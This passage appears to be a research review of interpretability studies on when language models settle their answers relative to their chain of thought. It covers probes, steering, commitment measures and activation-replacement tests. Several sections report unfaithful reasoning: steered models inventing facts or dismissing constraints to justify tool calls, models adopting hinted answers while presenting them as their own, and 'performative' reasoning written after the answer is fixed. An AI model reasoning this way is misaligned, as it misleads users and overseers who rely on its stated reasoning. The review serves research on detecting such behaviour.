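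Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered and unsteered responses. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the responses that had switched to a tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented a fact, a parameter or a user intention, and in the other five it had dismissed a constraint it had just acknowledged. When steering had removed a tool call, the reasoning usually became longer and more hesitant (18 of 27).

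The team describes this as rationalisation, and the examples support them. But the high count of invented facts is partly a result of the experiment's design. In the examples steered towards a tool call, the model had originally declined to make one, often because no tool fitted or a detail was missing. To call a tool anyway, the model almost has to invent the detail or ignore the mismatch. Steering it away from a tool call doesn't require this, because a cautious assistant can nearly always ask another question.

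### Answers that follow a hint

A misleading hint is a more natural cause of rationalisation than steering. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert had chosen A. If a model switched to the hinted option, they labelled its reasoning "motivated". They used a keyword filter to exclude chains that mentioned the hint, so the rest presented the answer as the model's own.

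Before the chain of thought began, their probes separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 0.65–0.82. These probes can fit curved boundaries and did better than linear ones. A harder task is to take only the cases where the model chose the hinted option and predict whether it would have chosen that option without the hint. On this task, probes used before the chain did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain. Probes used at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama.

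GPT-5-nano is a small model and was given a description of the task, whereas the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples. A language model fine-tuned on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. The probes also have an advantage on this task because they read the probed model's own activations. Whether a hint changed the answer depends on how that model would have answered without it, and its activations are a good source of evidence about that.

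Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to read the hinted option. In one test with Qwen3-8B, a probe at layer 20 recovered it with 99% accuracy at the start of the chain, near chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, the hint was readable at the end even when the model had rejected it. The study includes no steering or ablation, so it doesn't test whether the model uses what the probes read.

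### Predicting success, and what the text already reveals

Predicting whether an answer will be correct is a separate problem. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), earlier probes that read only the question could predict success on trivia but struggled with mathematical reasoning. This makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact may be apparent as soon as it has read the question, while a mistake in a long calculation hasn't happened yet.

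David's own probes used activations from slightly later, after four tokens of reasoning. On 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half easy and half hard, the AUC was 0.84. It was lower within each group, at 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones.

The gap suggests that part of the 0.84 comes from recognising hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. So 73% of its correct answers were to easy problems, compared with 18% of its incorrect ones. A predictor that knew only which group each problem came from would have an AUC of

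0.5 + (0.73 − 0.18) / 2 ≈ 0.77

The study's baselines, based on the length of the text so far and the uncertainty about the next token, reached at most 0.59, but they did not include the most important alternative. David also stopped each response after 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 chains reached that limit, so some of the "incorrect" answers may just be unfinished.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examines these problems more carefully than most work on the subject. It studies a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. An earlier version of its test had both problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to school-level maths questions counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of its readable answers with a limit of 448. The model had also often stated its conclusion before the point where the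 probe stopped reading, so the probe could have been checking an answer already in the text.

For the new test, Kirin used logic puzzles and read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding responses that had already stated an answer. Several predictors then tried to tell whether the eventual answer would be correct:

| What the predictor used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
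| Text, read by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| Text, read by a word-based classifier | 0.641 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |

The hidden states predict the answer better than the word-based classifier does, but not better than DeBERTa, a language model designed for classifying text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. However, DeBERTa's result is unstable. When Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the score for the hidden states rose to 0.777.

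A second set of 1,164 harder puzzles tested the influence of difficulty. The token probabilities plus six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, scored 0.681. Hidden states alone scored 0.683, and all of these combined scored 0.734. Adding the hidden states thus improved the score by 0.053, with an uncertainty range that just included zero.

Kirin then compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle, to hold difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But the word-based classifier did so in 75%. Both succeeded mostly on pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, so they may have detected that a response would reach its answer quickly. On the maths problems, the same comparison gave 53%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

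If a text-only baseline such as DeBERTa ties with the probe, the probe's score is poor evidence that the looped model represents its own chances of success, because the same score can be obtained from the wording. The tie doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation, however. A model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough text-only baseline could always match the probe, if necessary by running a copy of the model.

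### When a preference becomes stable

A probe at one position can't show when the model settled on an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure this without a probe. At every token of a response, they calculate how likely the model would be to give each verdict if it had to give one at that point:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.03, then δ = log(0.6/0.03) = log 20 ≈ 3.0. δ is positive when "yes" is more probable and negative when "no" is. When δ is 2 or −2, the more probable answer has 88% of the two answers' combined probability. The model counts as committed from the earliest token where δ favours its final answer by at least 2 and after which δ never changes sign.

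Suppose δ is 2.5, −0.4, 1.2, 2.3 and 3.1 over five tokens, and the model writes "yes" at the sixth. The first value is high enough, but the second is negative, which means the leading answer has changed to "no". The third is positive again but too low. Commitment therefore comes at the fourth token, two tokens before the answer.

If a model always picks its most likely next token, interrupting it and letting it continue from that point will produce exactly the same text as before. This test would therefore make the final answer appear fixed from the first token, whatever happened inside the model.

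Zhang and colleagues applied their measure to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two simple tasks: deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and deciding whether one sum is larger than another. Each response followed a set format that ended with a verdict. On the three versions of the even-number task, the model's preference became stable 17–20 tokens before the verdict. The verdict came after 41–54 tokens on average, so the preference usually became stable more than halfway through the response. On the comparison task, it became stable after about five tokens, 31 before the verdict.

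The model was always right about even numbers but right on only 84% of the comparisons. It also committed in advance to wrong answers, so the measure indicates what the model will say without showing whether it has solved the problem. The measure also depends on the wording of the verdict. In a stricter version of the experiment, the model still committed before the verdict, but fewer tokens ahead.

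Commitment in this sense can only be identified afterwards, since a preference that looks stable may still change. Commitment also doesn't show that the remaining text is useless. In a small experiment, Zhang's team could shift δ by steering, but this rarely changed the favoured answer and didn't reliably change what the model wrote.

### Why an early lean may not be a computed answer

The even-number task shows why predicting a yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of early computation. A model could lean towards "even" because of a superficial cue, then do the addition in its chain of thought. If the cue is right 80% of the time, a probe that detects this initial leaning will predict the final answer well, even though the written steps determine the answer in every case. Steering the initial leaning might also change the answer by changing how the reasoning starts. A leaning towards a particular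 four-digit number would be much harder to explain without a calculation, but the answer probes described here only distinguished between two options.

The early signal is strongest on tasks that a model can often answer from general knowledge or a quick comparison, such as spotting an iPhone in a war scene, judging an action unacceptable, or recognizing that no tool can serve a request. It is weaker for logical deductions, which need several steps. Cox and colleagues also found a weaker signal in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its answers were considerably less predictable in advance than those of the other models, except on anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering the model had almost no more effect than steering it in random directions.

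Their explanation is that such models' answers depend more on the written reasoning, because training rewarded reasoning that leads to good answers. This is plausible, but the steering failure may have another cause. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward components for each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiment because they thought this design required a different technique. Their probes did predict its tool decisions well before it started reasoning, so a model trained to reason can still make some decisions before it writes any reasoning.

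In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues use probes to separate a model's early belief from the visible reasoning that continues afterwards. They study "performative" reasoning, which a model writes after it has already settled on its answer. A probe alone can't establish that reasoning is performative in the sense of having no effect. Judged by a probe, the anachronism answers would have looked performative, yet a misleading chain of thought could change most of them. A model may still need its reasoning to check a preferred answer, and if the check usually confirms that answer, the probe will score highly whether or not the reasoning has an effect.

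### Directions that let a model answer directly

If a model has the answer before it reasons, the right push might make it answer without the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for such a push in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations. They proceeded in three steps:

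1. They ran each question with a chain of thought and saved the activations at its tokens.
2. They ran the question again with an instruction to give only the answer, and patched in one saved activation at a time at the last token of the prompt. Patches that led to the correct answer counted as "recovering" and the rest as "failed".
3. They averaged the two groups separately and calculated

direction = recovering average − 0.5 × failed average

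Before the model answered, the researchers rotated its activation to point along this direction without changing its length. For example, if the recovering average is (5, 3) and the failed average is (5, 1), the direction is (2.5, 2.5), so an activation of length 10 becomes about (7.1, 7.1).

| Method | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% | about 1 |
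| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% | 197 and 245 |
| Direct answer with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% | 19 |
| Direct answer with the task's average direction | 46% | 50% | 8 and 15 |

The result in the third row is impressive, but the method needs a finished chain and the correct answer to find each direction. On a question with two options, a patch that only pushes the model towards one of them will be right about half the time. Averaging only the patches that were right could therefore produce a direction that encodes the answer itself. This would explain how the directions also fixed 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both with and without a chain. A good control would build directions the same way from patches that lead to a particular wrong answer. If these work equally well, the original directions are supplying an answer rather than helping the model solve the problem.

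With these directions, Llama still did some of the work in the text rather than giving only a final answer. On a set of school-level maths problems, it wrote 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 in its usual chain of thought, and the shorter responses included brief calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71".

Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that writing out the chain isn't the shortest route to the answer. That is true when someone has already given the model the right direction for a question, but their other results suggest that the model can't easily find that direction by itself. Averaging the directions for a whole task gave no improvement, even on the questions used to make the average. They also trained a separate predictor to estimate each question's direction from the activation before the answer, but accuracy was the same as with no direction.

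## Separating computed values from copied inputs

Arithmetic is a better test of early computation than yes-or-no questions, because the answer can be any digit and the researcher knows every intermediate value. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used short sums to test when models compute their answers. They conclude that a model has no answer when it finishes reading the problem, and that it computes each sub-answer while writing the chain of thought.

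### Reading sub-answers before and during the chain

A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt includes three worked examples that restate and solve each equation, so the model writes "B = 5" (the sub-answer) before "A = 6". The team trained a separate linear probe for every layer, token position and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training set. They counted a value as computed from the first token where a probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate.

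In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain read the sub-answer with 50.5% accuracy and the final answer with 17.9%. Within the chain, accuracy was 95–100% for almost every value the model needed. The other eight models showed a similar pattern. In five of the nine models, accuracy on the final answer before the chain was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that those probes were just predicting the most common digit.

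Kudo et al. also patched in activations from other problems, one equation and four layers at a time. Patches in the chain often changed the final answer, while patches in the problem statement had little effect. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the chain. But the chain restates "B = 2 + 3", so the model could add the numbers there, even if it had already computed 5 earlier without using that result later.

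When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without a chain of thought, it was right 77.8% of the time, and no probe reached 90%. Kudo and colleagues infer that when a model fails, the sub-answers are probably not represented. However, the probes predict the correct values, not the model's answers. If the activations contained exactly the answers the model gives, a probe would be right only about 78% of the time, so a 90% threshold is too high for this setting. The best probe for the final answer reached 80.7%.

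### A probe that does the addition itself

Suppose the activation at the end of the prompt contains only copies of the digits in 2 + 3, stored as (*x*, *y*) = (2, 3). A linear probe can give each possible sum *s* the score

score(*s*) = 2*s*(*x* + *y*) − *s*²

The scores for 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24, so the probe outputs 5. It would also be right for any other pair of digits, including pairs missing from its training data. The probe, rather than the model, does the addition.

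A probe can also miss a value that the model has computed. Suppose the model stores the sum by adding 0.1 per unit along some direction, so that 5 adds 0.5 and 9 adds 0.9. If the wording of one question adds 3.0 along the same direction and the wording of another adds 2.6, the total along that direction is 3.5 for both questions, and the probe can't distinguish a sum of 5 from a sum of 9.

Kudo's results give some reason to suspect the first problem. In one version, the prompt included an extra equation that the model didn't need. The team takes the probes' low accuracy on its value as a sign that the model skips unnecessary work. But before the chain of thought, probes read the unneeded value with 43.7% accuracy and the needed sub-answer with 47.7%, so at this stage their accuracy depended little on whether the model needed the value.

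### Control tasks for probes

Researchers worried about what probes learn well before they studied chains of thought. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They define

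selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on it and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the network could have learned much of it by memorising words.

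*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, and claims that this method needs less tuning of the probe.

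Control tasks are still in use, for example in Mehrafarin and Konstas's work on chain-of-thought activations, but they wouldn't show whether the model or the probe computed a sum. The equivalent control would give each equation a random digit, so that "2 + 3" might always be 8. Kudo's test equations never appear in the training data, so a probe trained on these random digits couldn't have memorised the test labels and would score near chance. The original probe would then look highly selective, even if it was only adding copied digits.

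### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tries to separate these possibilities with minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. The study is a November 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, who fixed the decision rules for most of the experiments in advance. It covers two standard Qwen2.5 models and two Ouro models, which are looped like the one Kirin studied.

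Shalev Merin took a set of mathematical word problems and wrote ten versions of each, changing only the last digit of one number. He recorded the activation at the last prompt token and subtracted the average over the ten versions, which removes everything they share, including the wording. He then tested whether a probe could predict the digit from what remained, using problems that weren't in its training data. The table compares this probe's accuracy with that of the best ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

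| Model | Minimal pairs | Ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | Ordinary probe, 45,249 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.96 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.91 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The digit was clearly present and only had to be copied from the question, but the best ordinary probe read it about half the time, and only at Qwen2.5-7B's last layer. This is probably because, as in the example of 5 and 9, changing a digit alters the activation much less than changing the question does.

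Irrelevant words also left a trace. In Ouro-1.4B, tests using minimal pairs identified the colour of benches mentioned in an unrelated sentence with 99–100% accuracy. If any input can leave a trace where the answer begins, a probe that seems to read a computed value there may be using the inputs instead.

The minimal-pair method needs other versions of the same question, so it can test whether a digit is present but can't read a digit from a single new prompt. The failure of ordinary probes also matters less for Kudo's problems, which all have the same format. On prompts that differed only in their numbers, ordinary probes read the digits almost perfectly. Shalev Merin still found one exception when recreating Kudo's problems. At the last prompt token, an ordinary probe read one of the two digits in the sub-answer's equation with only 59% accuracy, although the minimal-pair method read it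 perfectly. The 90% rule would have counted this digit as absent at that token.

### Four tests for a computed value

Shalev Merin's protocol varies the input digits together and puts a candidate value, such as *a* + *b*, through four main tests:

1. **Compare it with copies.** The same probe is trained on nothing but the exact input digits, and only accuracy above that score counts. The target is usually the remainder after division by 5, which is hard to get by adding up copies because sums of 1 and 6 need the same label while 3 needs another. A higher score shows that the model has combined the digits in some way.
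2. **Change the operation.** Twin problems differ only in whether they add or subtract. A computed value should change with the operation.
3. **Compare it with generic mixing.** A network that mixes its inputs at random can make both *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* readable, so the second test needs a threshold that random mixtures don't reach.
4. **Replace it.** The experimenter replaces only the candidate's directions with those from another problem and checks whether the output changes to match. The directions must first have any overlap with the copied digits removed, or the change could work by altering a copy.

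The second test measures how much of the variation left after removing the copies each value explains:

*D*₊ = share for *a* + *b* − share for *a* − *b*, on addition problems

*D*₋ = share for *a* − *b* − share for *a* + *b*, on subtraction problems

*I* = (*D*₊ + *D*₋) / 2

A general preference for differences lowers *D*₊ and raises *D*₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out of *I*. Passing requires both *D* values to be positive and *I* to be at least 30% of the average share for the value the problem needs. Shalev Merin set the 30% threshold using 420 sets of artificial activations that contained copies and random mixtures but no computed value. The highest ratio of *I* to the average share in those sets was 19%, and none of 420 new sets passed.

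### Checks where the answer is known

To check whether the protocol can detect computed values, Shalev Merin tried it on values that a model certainly computes. The first version of the operation test failed. It compared probe accuracies just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a sub-answer, but at that point a probe could read even random functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the correct function from the others. The version based on shares of variation passed new checks in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

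The most useful check of the replacement test involves a value that the model never writes. Qwen2.5-7B completed "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for 1,038 cities. Shalev Merin replaced activations in the middle layers with those for a city in another country, and counted how often the answer became that country's capital:

| What he replaced | At the city's last token | At the last prompt token |
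|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 85% | 0% |
| Country directions, with the copied city name removed | 79% | 0% |
| Directions for the copied city name | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

From layer 12 onwards, a simple readout at the last prompt token identified the country 92–100% of the time. But replacing the whole activation at that token had no effect up to layer 20, so the model wasn't using the country information there. A probe at that token alone would have identified the country correctly but wrongly suggested that the model used it there. The J-lens swaps on two-hop questions don't show which position matters, because Gurnee's team made them at every position at once.

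The operation test doesn't distinguish these cases either. In all five small transformers trained from scratch, the replacement test detected a hidden value that the model used eight tokens later. The operation test was also positive there, but it was positive at positions where the value was readable and unused as well. It was also positive on one of 270 further sets of artificial activations with no computed value. A positive operation test is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the replacement test provides evidence of whether the model uses it.

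### Hidden intermediate values in looped models

When Ouro-1.4B had to answer school-level maths problems directly, its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 20% after two and 23% after four. Most of the gain came from the second loop, which also helps on benchmarks without arithmetic. The gain is therefore poor evidence for some researchers' hope that the extra loops in a model like Ouro work as a hidden chain of thought.

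Shalev Merin gave Ouro problems such as 30 + 30 − 13, where the model never writes the intermediate value 60. He supplied the first digit of the answer, 4, and read the activation just before the model wrote the 7. On addition problems, *a* + *b* explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and *a* − *b* explained 0.4%. On subtraction problems, *a* + *b* explained 0.1% and *a* − *b* explained 0.8%. The needed value therefore explained more than the other value by 0.2 percentage points on addition (*D*₊) and 0.7 on subtraction (*D*₋). The average of these differences, *I*, is 0.45 points, about 64% of the 0.7% that the needed value explained on average. This passes the operation test, although the signal is tiny.

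Even this pass has another explanation. The protocol tracks only last digits, and *a* + *b* always ends in the same digit as the answer plus *c*. Here, 7 + 3 ends in 0, as does 60. The activation might contain the answer mixed with a copy of 13, even if the model never computed 60. Replacing the directions for *a* + *b* changed the answer as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions. Shalev Merin leaves open whether Ouro uses the value of *a* + *b*.

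He also cites Lu and colleagues, who applied a logit lens to another looped model, Huginn, and found no intermediate values. Since even a copied digit can be hard to read, that result is only weak evidence that Huginn does not compute them.

### Kudo's claim retested

Shalev Merin then applied the protocol to Kudo's two-step problems in Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary probe decoded the sub-answer with 64% accuracy before the chain of thought began, and the model had combined the digits in a way that copying alone could not explain. Both results suggest that the model computes the sub-answer early, but the operation test was inconclusive.

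In a shorter chain that didn't restate the equations, replacing the whole activation at the end of the sub-answer's equation changed the model's written sub-answer in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit's directions had the same effect. Replacing the sub-answer's own directions changed it in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after removing their overlap with the copied digit's directions. The model seems to work mostly from the copied digit. However, the operation test was also inconclusive three tokens before Qwen wrote a value it certainly computed, so an inconclusive result doesn't show that the sub-answer was absent. The protocol therefore can't establish whether a model writing a chain has the sub-answer in advance.

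The experiments without a chain are more informative because they replace whole activations and don't depend on finding the right directions. Take two problems with the same answer:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, so B = 5 and A = 6
- A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1, so B = 4 and A = 6

If the model carries B forward on its own, inserting the second problem's activations after the equation for B should make the first problem give 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither problem's answer. Shalev Merin replaced the activations at every layer for all five tokens between that equation and the token just before the answer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing the activations at the digit that differed produced it in 88–90%. This supports Kudo's claim for a sub-answer carried on its own.

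This design can't detect a finished answer because both problems have the same answer. In a second set of pairs, the answers differed, and replacing the same five tokens produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. This is below the 10% threshold Shalev Merin had set in advance, but the model may still carry the answer weakly before writing it. A later analysis traced most of the effect to the "=" in "A =", the last of the five tokens. In Kudo's format, this token is part of the output, so the effect doesn't necessarily mean that the model had an answer when it finished reading the problem.

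The digits in the question also kept affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28. This is consistent with a model that combines them only at the end, or one that has memorised the answers to such small sums. The retest covers one of Kudo's nine models and one of five difficulty levels, and its results without a chain come only from single-digit problems that the model answered correctly. With larger numbers, the model would be less likely to have memorised the answers and might be more likely to work out the sub-answer early.
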